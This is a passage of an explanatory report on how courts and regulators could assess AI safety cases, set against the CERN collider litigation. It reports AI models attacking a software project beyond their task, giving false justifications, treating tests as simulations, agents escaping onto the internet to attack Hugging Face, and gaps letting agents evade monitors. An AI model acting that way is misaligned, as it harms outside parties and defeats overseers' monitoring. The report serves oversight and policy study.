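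With about four additions, Mythos 5 started to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was fake, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning", though they had only indirect evidence that training had caused it.

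They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave in runs where it did not. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
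| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the score supports a different argument for each. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so its score is weak evidence that it would not try if the attack were easier.

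The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret too. These models considered whether they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell whether the newer models behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about this, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

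Anthropic said it changed its rating to "low rather than very low" because such incidents had been disclosed. Besides AISI's disclosure, Anthropic itself had reported on 30 July three cases in which its models got into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later found a fourth.

These incidents count most directly against the argument that the models would not try. They are weaker evidence about safeguards, because the testers had switched off the ones that block hacking. But Anthropic found that the system it uses to check logs afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's false justifications made its actions look acceptable. That weakens the claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works less well when that reasoning mistakenly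 treats the model's actions as acceptable.

### How the evidence differs from CERN's

AI developers have no natural experiment comparable to cosmic rays. Their nearest substitute is experience with earlier models, which is a poor one because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, whereas a proton collision at a given energy is the same in space as in the collider. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while an unreleased model scored 62.8%.

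Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than courts can rule on it. The white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano relied on in 2008 still support the same argument about the LHC. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after about three months, whereas the German courts took four years to resolve Schröter's claims. At that pace, a judge would be ruling on a model that few people still used, with evidence that might not apply to its successors.

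Tests may miss problems even in a current model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during internal use.

An AI model might behave differently when it is being observed, whereas a white dwarf would not. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. AISI also put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, and the agent identified the organisation running it. An expert reviewing an AI safety case would therefore have to consider what the model had inferred about each test.

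Critics could check CERN's argument because nearly everything in it was public. Plaga read Giddings and Mangano's paper and found what he thought was a gap, and they could check his calculation in turn. AI developers withhold some of their evidence. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that it thought would help people misuse its models or reveal too much commercial information, though METR saw the full text. Even in AISI's investigation, only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted records of what the models had done. An outside critic of an AI model would find it much harder than Plaga did to write the kind of detailed warning that the German judges required.

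Sometimes even the developer hasn't read the evidence. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed some records that also showed internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. So Anthropic wrote its February and April reports without knowing about the January incident, although the record of it already existed.

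CERN's LSAG found "no conceivable danger", while Anthropic admits to a risk and calls it low. Anthropic's answer is more candid, but it would be harder to defend under the German rule that an apocalyptic outcome must be "practically excluded". Several of Anthropic's claims are about expected harm, roughly the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. A judge would have to ask how much of a "low" expected harm came from a small chance of a catastrophe.

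### Why AI is easier to test than a collider

An AI safety case has a large advantage over the LSAG report because people can test the system before they rely on it. Nobody could have safely made a black hole to see what it would do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it for unauthorised attacks. Another AI model simulated the scenarios, so no real person was at risk. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

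Researchers can also repeat a test on an AI model and change one thing at a time. AISI ran most models through each of its 100 scenarios three to five times. When it replayed the July incident, it could add facts to the model's summary a few at a time and see whether the model's answers or actions changed. AI models also make smaller mistakes that people can study before a catastrophe happens, whereas with a stable black hole there might have been no such warning.

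Some of this evidence would be easier for a judge to understand than astrophysics. The models write out much of their reasoning in English, and a judge doesn't need training in machine learning to see that the year being 2026 is no sign of a simulation. But the written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. AISI lists this among the limitations of its investigation, and adds that its results come only from hacking tests and may not apply to other situations.

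Outside tests can depend on the developers too. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run its simulations and classify the results. According to eWeek, Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's testing before release, so AISI's results for that model came later.

Anthropic's simulations found harmful behaviour by Mythos 5.1 far more often than AISI's did. eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. AISI saw Mythos 5.1 try to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs (0.3%). The two organisations counted different things, so both figures could be right, but a judge who saw only one would be misled about the model. A court-appointed expert could ask Anthropic and AISI to run each other's tests and explain why their results differ.

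## How an AI safety case could come before a judge

A judge could appoint such an expert only in a case that someone had the right to bring. In late 2026 the most likely plaintiff is a state attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state, who can sue a developer for misleading or endangering the public. At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November.

### What the statutes make developers write

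California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, these companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous abilities and the risks from models they use internally. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime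 without human oversight, or by evading control.

This falls short of a safety case, because the developer has to describe its methods and results but doesn't have to argue that the model is safe enough. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* describes the statute as requiring companies to commit to their own plan. A company breaks the law if it publishes nothing, departs from its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court therefore couldn't punish a developer under the statute for honestly following a poor plan. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

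Supporters and critics disagree about how much this achieves. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own precautions and government bodies checking their claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits because of opponents' concerns.

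A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried instead that companies would avoid liability for false statements by saying nothing about catastrophe. A large developer cannot stay completely silent, because it must provide the required summaries, but nothing stops it from writing them vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators have amended it to follow California's law closely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens will not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can also make and enforce rules.

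Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers, from 2028, to pay an independent auditor each year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor can see unredacted documents. A judge would then have an outsider's account of whether the developer kept its promises, though the auditor doesn't have to say whether those promises were adequate.

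The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Signatories send the European Commission a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The Commission can fine developers under the Act from August 2026. It can therefore reject a developer's argument that a model's risks are acceptable, which no American attorney general can do under the state statutes.

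### Suits by state attorneys general

In July 2026, agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The incident led to California's biggest case, but state officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The threshold mostly requires a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

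California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

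To decide the unfair competition claim, a judge would compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. Bonta says the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while breaking its own internal policies. To decide the public nuisance claim, the judge would have to determine whether the experiments themselves endangered the public, which is much closer to deciding whether the precautions were good enough. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

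Eight other states had sued in October, each in its own courts. Those suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers, but the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Idaho probably wouldn't need to prove that to win on consumer protection. The eight judges could also disagree about the same safety documents, or never rule, for instance if the cases settle. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media with an $18 billion settlement, which also resolved claims by nearly every state.

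In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, PPC Land reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

### Injury claims and challenges by developers

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that people who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have filed dozens of private suits. These plaintiffs allege a past injury, so they avoid the main obstacle that Wagner faced. A court would ask whether the product was defective or the company careless, and whether the defect or carelessness caused the harm. The safety report would be one piece of evidence, useful mostly for showing what the company knew. An injury claim can make a developer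 more careful in future, but it comes too late to prevent the injury.

A developer could also bring its safety case to court by challenging a regulator that had rejected it. New York judges reviewing an agency's decision generally ask whether it had a rational basis. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine under the AI Act, but European judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission and check its facts and reasoning. Judges in either place would mostly review an official's assessment of the safety case.

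President Trump opened another kind of dispute in December 2025, when he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order. A judge in such a case would decide whether a state may regulate AI developers at all, and could do so without assessing a safety report.

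| Route | What the developer must write | Who may bring the case | What the court would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, and a risk summary for each new model | The attorney general | Whether the documents exist, are materially true and match what the developer did |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A framework and risk summaries | The attorney general, with some enforcement by the financial regulator | Missing reports, false statements and, in a developer's challenge, the regulator's reasoning |
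| Illinois's law, with audits from 2028 | A framework, risk summaries and a published audit report | The attorney general | Whether the developer complied, with the auditor's findings as evidence |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and, under the code, an argument that the risks are acceptable | A developer challenging the Commission | Whether the Commission's facts and reasoning hold up |
| Consumer protection | Nothing in particular | State attorneys general, and some consumers | Whether the developer misled people |
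| Public nuisance | Nothing | Mainly public officials | Whether the developer's conduct endangered the public |
| Injury claim | Nothing | The injured person or the family | Whether a defect or carelessness caused the harm |

### What the judge allowed in Musk v. OpenAI

The clearest example of an American court hearing an expert on severe AI risk is Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, although the case was not about that risk. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their promise to run it as a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026 and warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, as SecurityWeek reported.

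Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted the jury to hear about human extinction, which he called "a real risk". "I believe you may believe that," the judge answered. When he pointed to expert opinion, she said that plenty of people might not want to leave humanity's future to Musk either, "but it doesn't matter". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* recounts the exchange. She was ruling on relevance, since the jury could decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its funders without knowing how likely extinction was.

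She did let Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testify about risks in general, including cybersecurity threats, misalignment and the danger of a winner-take-all race. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, he was Musk's only expert witness on the technology itself, and his testimony didn't show that OpenAI had broken a particular commitment.

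After two hours the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB reports in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court had heard a leading expert on AI risk in person, which Judge Gillmor's court apparently never did in the collider case, but the case still ended on a point unrelated to the science.

### Would a private plaintiff have standing?

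The three state statutes leave enforcement to public officials, so a citizen who fears an AI catastrophe would have to sue on another legal basis, such as nuisance or negligence. In a federal court, the citizen would also have to show a credible threat of harm, which Wagner failed to do.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer would have much better evidence than Wagner's 50% figure, because Anthropic itself admits that its models pose a risk. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A court could also give orders to an American developer, which it could not do with CERN.

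The plaintiff would still have to connect these admissions to a likely injury of their own. In a 2013 surveillance case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court held that a feared injury must be "certainly impending", though it accepted that a substantial risk has sometimes been enough. The known incidents mostly involved agents breaking into computers, and a judge might find too many uncertain steps between those incidents and the plaintiff's death. An order against one company would also leave its competitors free to continue. OpenAI's point that every major lab has found the same problem would help it make this argument.

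A plaintiff who feared only extinction would therefore probably lose. A company already attacked by escaped agents would have standing to sue over the damage, and a record of 80 losses of control would help it argue that the agents might attack again. State attorneys general could sue most easily. California law lets Attorney General Bonta sue in the name of the people to stop unfair competition, so he doesn't have to show that OpenAI threatens him personally. The California Attorney General's complaint in an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, explains this power.

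### Would a warning about AI pass the German test?

Schröter failed in Germany because she gave no coherent, checkable account of how the collider would cause a disaster. Someone warning about AI could build most of one from published research. AISI replayed Mythos 5's attack in simulations and counted how often the model repeated it. Anthropic conceded that its log-checking system would probably have missed the model's behaviour in one incident. A critic could use both findings to argue that a particular safeguard would fail, and other researchers could check the argument.

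The last step would be harder, because a model could attack a software project without being able to kill millions of people. A claimant who assumed that later models would do so would repeat Schröter's mistake of using a prediction as its own evidence. The claimant would have to explain what the model would do, which abilities it would need and why the people in charge would not stop it in time.

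German judges also expect a critic's assumptions to fit the field's established knowledge. This would be easier in AI than it was in physics, because AI researchers have no settled theory of when a model will misbehave, so there is less to contradict. A carefully argued warning would probably meet this standard, but that alone would not win the case.

### Is AI more like the collider or a nuclear reactor?

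The German court was stricter about reactors than about the collider because everyone agreed that reactors contained something deadly, whereas the government denied that the collider posed any danger. A lawyer who wanted the stricter standard for AI could rely largely on what developers and governments have said. OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and doesn't deny that its agents attacked Hugging Face. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that advanced AI might pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Singer and colleagues think that once-hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". On this view, the dispute is about whether safeguards work, as it was with reactors.

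A developer's lawyer could answer that these statements concede much less than they seem to. The legislature referred only to "concern" that AI systems "could" have such capabilities. California found that the Hugging Face attack did not reach its reporting threshold, and OpenAI told reporters that a review of its misaligned models had found nothing else close to that attack. Nobody can measure a model's tendency to seize control, or show that it has one, whereas an engineer can measure the radioactive material in a reactor. A developer can admit that models break into computers during tests and deny, without contradicting itself, that they might end civilisation.

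For hacking, the comparison with nuclear power is clearly better, because developers accept that the ability exists and needs controls. Help with biological weapons is similar, since developers build filters to block it. A catastrophic loss of control falls somewhere in between, because people have seen models escape only on a small scale. But a developer that publishes a numbered argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can't easily tell a court that the hazard is imaginary, the way the German government did about black holes.

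The comparison would help a court less with AI than it does with reactors, because a judge reviewing a nuclear licence has a regulator's findings to rely on, while a judge applying the American AI statutes would often have only the developer's report.

### A misleading safety report

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical company whose monitor missed six of 600 sabotage attempts, releases its model. An employee then tells California's attorney general that in two of those six attempts the model gave itself full control of a server. The state sues under SB 53, alleging that Northgate misled the public when it wrote that the model could not sabotage its systems unnoticed.

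| Point in dispute | Main documents | Where an expert would help |
|---|---|---|
| The law covers Northgate | Training records and company accounts | Little need |
| The claim was about catastrophic risk or how Northgate manages it | The safety report and Northgate's framework | Explaining how sabotage inside one company could cause harm on that scale |
| The claim was false or misleading | Records of the 600 tests | Working out what the model did in the six missed attempts |
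| The error was material | The full test results and the decision to release | Saying whether the error changes the estimate of the risk |
| Northgate wrote it reasonably and in good faith | Drafts, reviewers' comments and staff messages | Saying what a competent developer would have concluded |

The state would have to prove the first four points, and Northgate would probably have to prove the last. Northgate might do best on the second, by arguing that its claim concerned ordinary security inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk of a model escaping oversight during internal use, which would help the state. But the state would still have to connect the sabotage to the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

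The attorney general could demand documents by subpoena before suing and through discovery afterwards. Either could run into difficulty. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years anything it redacts from a published document, but the publication rules don't require it to keep its raw test records. If Northgate had deleted the records of the six attempts before anyone objected, the state might not be able to show what the model had done.

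Each side would hire an expert to interpret the missed attempts, and the judge could appoint a third, because California's Evidence Code gives judges a power similar to the federal one. The expert's task would be manageable, since the question is whether one sentence was misleading about 600 tests. If Northgate had written that its monitor missed six attempts and that two of them gave the model control of a server, the state would probably lose this claim, no matter how dangerous the model was.

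The state could add a claim for unfair competition, as Bonta did against OpenAI. For that claim, it would have to show that the report was likely to mislead people, but it wouldn't have to prove anything about catastrophic risk. If the state won under SB 53, Northgate, which has yearly revenue of more than $500 million, would pay up to $1 million per violation. The state would probably need the public-nuisance claim to make the company stop using the model until it had a better monitor. The judge would then have to decide whether the monitor was good enough.

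## Whether independent experts on AI can be found

If California sued Northgate, the judge would need someone outside the company to explain what the model did in the six missed attempts. The other two views also depend on outsiders. An agency can assess safety cases only if it hires people who understand them, and a judge can use Johnson's four questions to see that an outside check is needed but would still have to find someone to do it.

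An independent expert should have no stake in the answer, enough skill to understand the evidence, access to it, and the freedom to publish what they find. For the collider, it was hardest to find someone with no stake, because about half the world's particle physicists did their research at CERN. Access was easy, because an astronomer who doubted Giddings and Mangano could read their paper and look up the white dwarfs without asking CERN. But an outside expert on AI needs the developer's permission to see most of the evidence that matters.

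### Who pays the evaluators

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, does not charge developers for its assessments. It also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running its models. The credits paid for experiments, so they gave METR little reason to flatter OpenAI.

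METR depends on OpenAI's cooperation much more than on its money. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few experts are so open about such pressure, but a lawyer cross-examining Wijk or a colleague would ask which judgment calls were affected.

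Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, wrote that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time and that it still wanted donors who would commit millions over the long term (Apollo Research, 2024). In the same update it described growing partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft.

The UK's AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on donors or customers. But it can't always get access to a model before release. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. AISI would also be a poor choice of expert in a case about Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, because the attack happened during one of AISI's own tests.

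Academics with secure posts can usually publish what they like. Stuart Russell could criticise the whole industry from the witness stand in Musk's lawsuit without risking his job. But a professor normally works with released models and published papers, which don't show whether a company's internal monitor was switched on.

A developer's lawyer might also argue that evaluators are biased towards finding danger. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls public outside assessments "urgently needed", and an organisation that exists to look for scheming models would have less work if there were none. CERN's physicists, by contrast, had an incentive to find the collider safe. A judge can allow for either bias by asking the expert for evidence that other people can check, though such evidence is harder to provide when the developer keeps it confidential.

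### What developers let them see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final launch candidates, to assessors including METR, Apollo and the US and British government institutes. According to OpenAI, outside teams use their own methods in such work.

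Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A model might do serious damage inside the company long before the company releases it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester with only the model can't see those. An expert assessing Northgate's report would have the same problem, because Northgate's argument is about its monitor as much as its model.

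In September 2026 several developers promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as their own employees. The following month, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR this access and that the arrangement raised questions about independence. An evaluator who works among a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, which was Johnson's worry about CERN.

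OpenAI's first step was more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

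Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests by Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve. The staff can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

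The restriction on internal models would matter in court. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so an evaluator working under Transluce's terms could have found warning signs in such a model and been unable to tell the public. The board committee would have known, and a judge might be able to order OpenAI to hand over the committee's copy of the evaluator's findings.

Apollo's agreement led to a public argument within three weeks. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They planned to check four claims, which Apollo had set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

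1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, the evaluators could check part of the first claim and very little of the other three. The agreement does let Apollo explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

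| Evaluator | Source of money | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The British government | Models that developers agree to provide | Its own findings, though it redacts some records |
| METR | No fees from developers for assessments, but some free computing | Internal code, documents and staff, for days or weeks at a time | What remains after the developer's redactions |
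| Apollo Research | Partly donors | Selected models and training records at OpenAI, with the scope in dispute | Two reports, with an account of how any redactions affect them |
| Academics | Universities and grants | Mostly released models and published research | Almost anything |

Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, since a company that gives an evaluator its source code is also relying on the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models, and in May tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses.

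### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR's review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents is one of the deepest outside checks of a developer so far. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system from 21 July to 11 August, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, its documents and the instructions it gave the monitoring model, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

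They found several gaps through which an agent could have avoided the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

Their full report ran to 61 pages, and the public got a short summary on 22 October. METR had agreed to this beforehand. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential "in its sole discretion", and that METR had no automatic right to describe what OpenAI had removed. METR says it endorses every finding it published. So a reader can trust the summary but can't know what is missing from it, and the missing part might matter most in a lawsuit. A judge could let both sides see that part and protect trade secrets by sealing it.

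The summary was also out of date when it appeared, because the researchers had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it. A judge who read the summary in October would have learned a lot about the July system, but not how it had changed since.

David Rein of METR had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year, with a result closer to what a court would want. METR (2026) reported in March that Rein had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, many of which Anthropic had described in a published risk report. He found several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the report's major claims. A judge could use such a finding because it relates the weaknesses to the developer's own claims.

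### The dismissed researchers

Outside evaluators learn a lot from talking to a company's staff, who know which records exist and which tests went badly. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

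The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that "talking to METR" was his job. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

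Both accounts could be partly true. A company can welcome an evaluator and still insist that staff share information only through an agreed channel, and developers would let fewer evaluators in if employees ignored the rules. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the breach was serious. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns, but better evidence that talking to an outside evaluator can be risky for an employee, even one whose job includes it. The three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

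In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says its terms bar it from publishing information from such discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what evidence Apollo can publish.

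A court has an advantage because it can order an employee to testify under oath. An employee who answers a judge's question is much harder to accuse of leaking than one who volunteers the same facts to METR.

### How far experts agree

Even a well-chosen expert helps a judge less if another expert would have said the opposite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gives one measure of such disagreement, using a task of choosing between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. Humans agreed with experts' labels an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model.

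By that estimate, people would disagree with the experts on nearly one pair in four, compared with half of the pairs if they tossed a coin.

The models' result is weaker than it looks. Sixty percent of 92 pairs is about 55, and by a simple calculation a model that guessed every time would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The 60% was also the best score among the models tested, and testing more models makes it likelier that one will score well by luck. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results don't support the idea that a judge could save money by asking an AI model which side's expert is right.

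The 77% figure is for choosing between two proposals, which is partly a prediction about which will work out, and sensible people make different predictions. Much of a safety case is more factual, so the figure doesn't mean that experts would disagree about a quarter of it. Two competent engineers with the same records should agree on whether Northgate's model took control of a server, but they might well disagree about whether it would do so again outside a test. Anthropic and AISI disagreed in this way about why Mythos 5's successors did better.

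So how much trust an appointed expert's answers deserve would depend on the question. One expert might be enough to establish what happened. A judge would do better with a panel when asking how likely a catastrophe is, and would need to ask each member how many of their colleagues would object. Even agreement among the panel would not settle the matter, since the physicists who said in 1999 that no collider could make a black hole also agreed with each other.

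### Compared with particle physics

In some ways a judge would have more experts to choose from with AI than with the collider. Nobody in 2008 had a full-time job checking whether physics experiments might end the world, whereas METR, Apollo and AISI now employ people to test AI models. There are also several developers, so an expert who has worked with one may have no connection with another, though an expert who works for a rival has a different conflict of interest. Some of the most important questions don't need a specialist in AI. A security engineer can find out what a monitor failed to record, and a statistician can say how much 600 tests prove.

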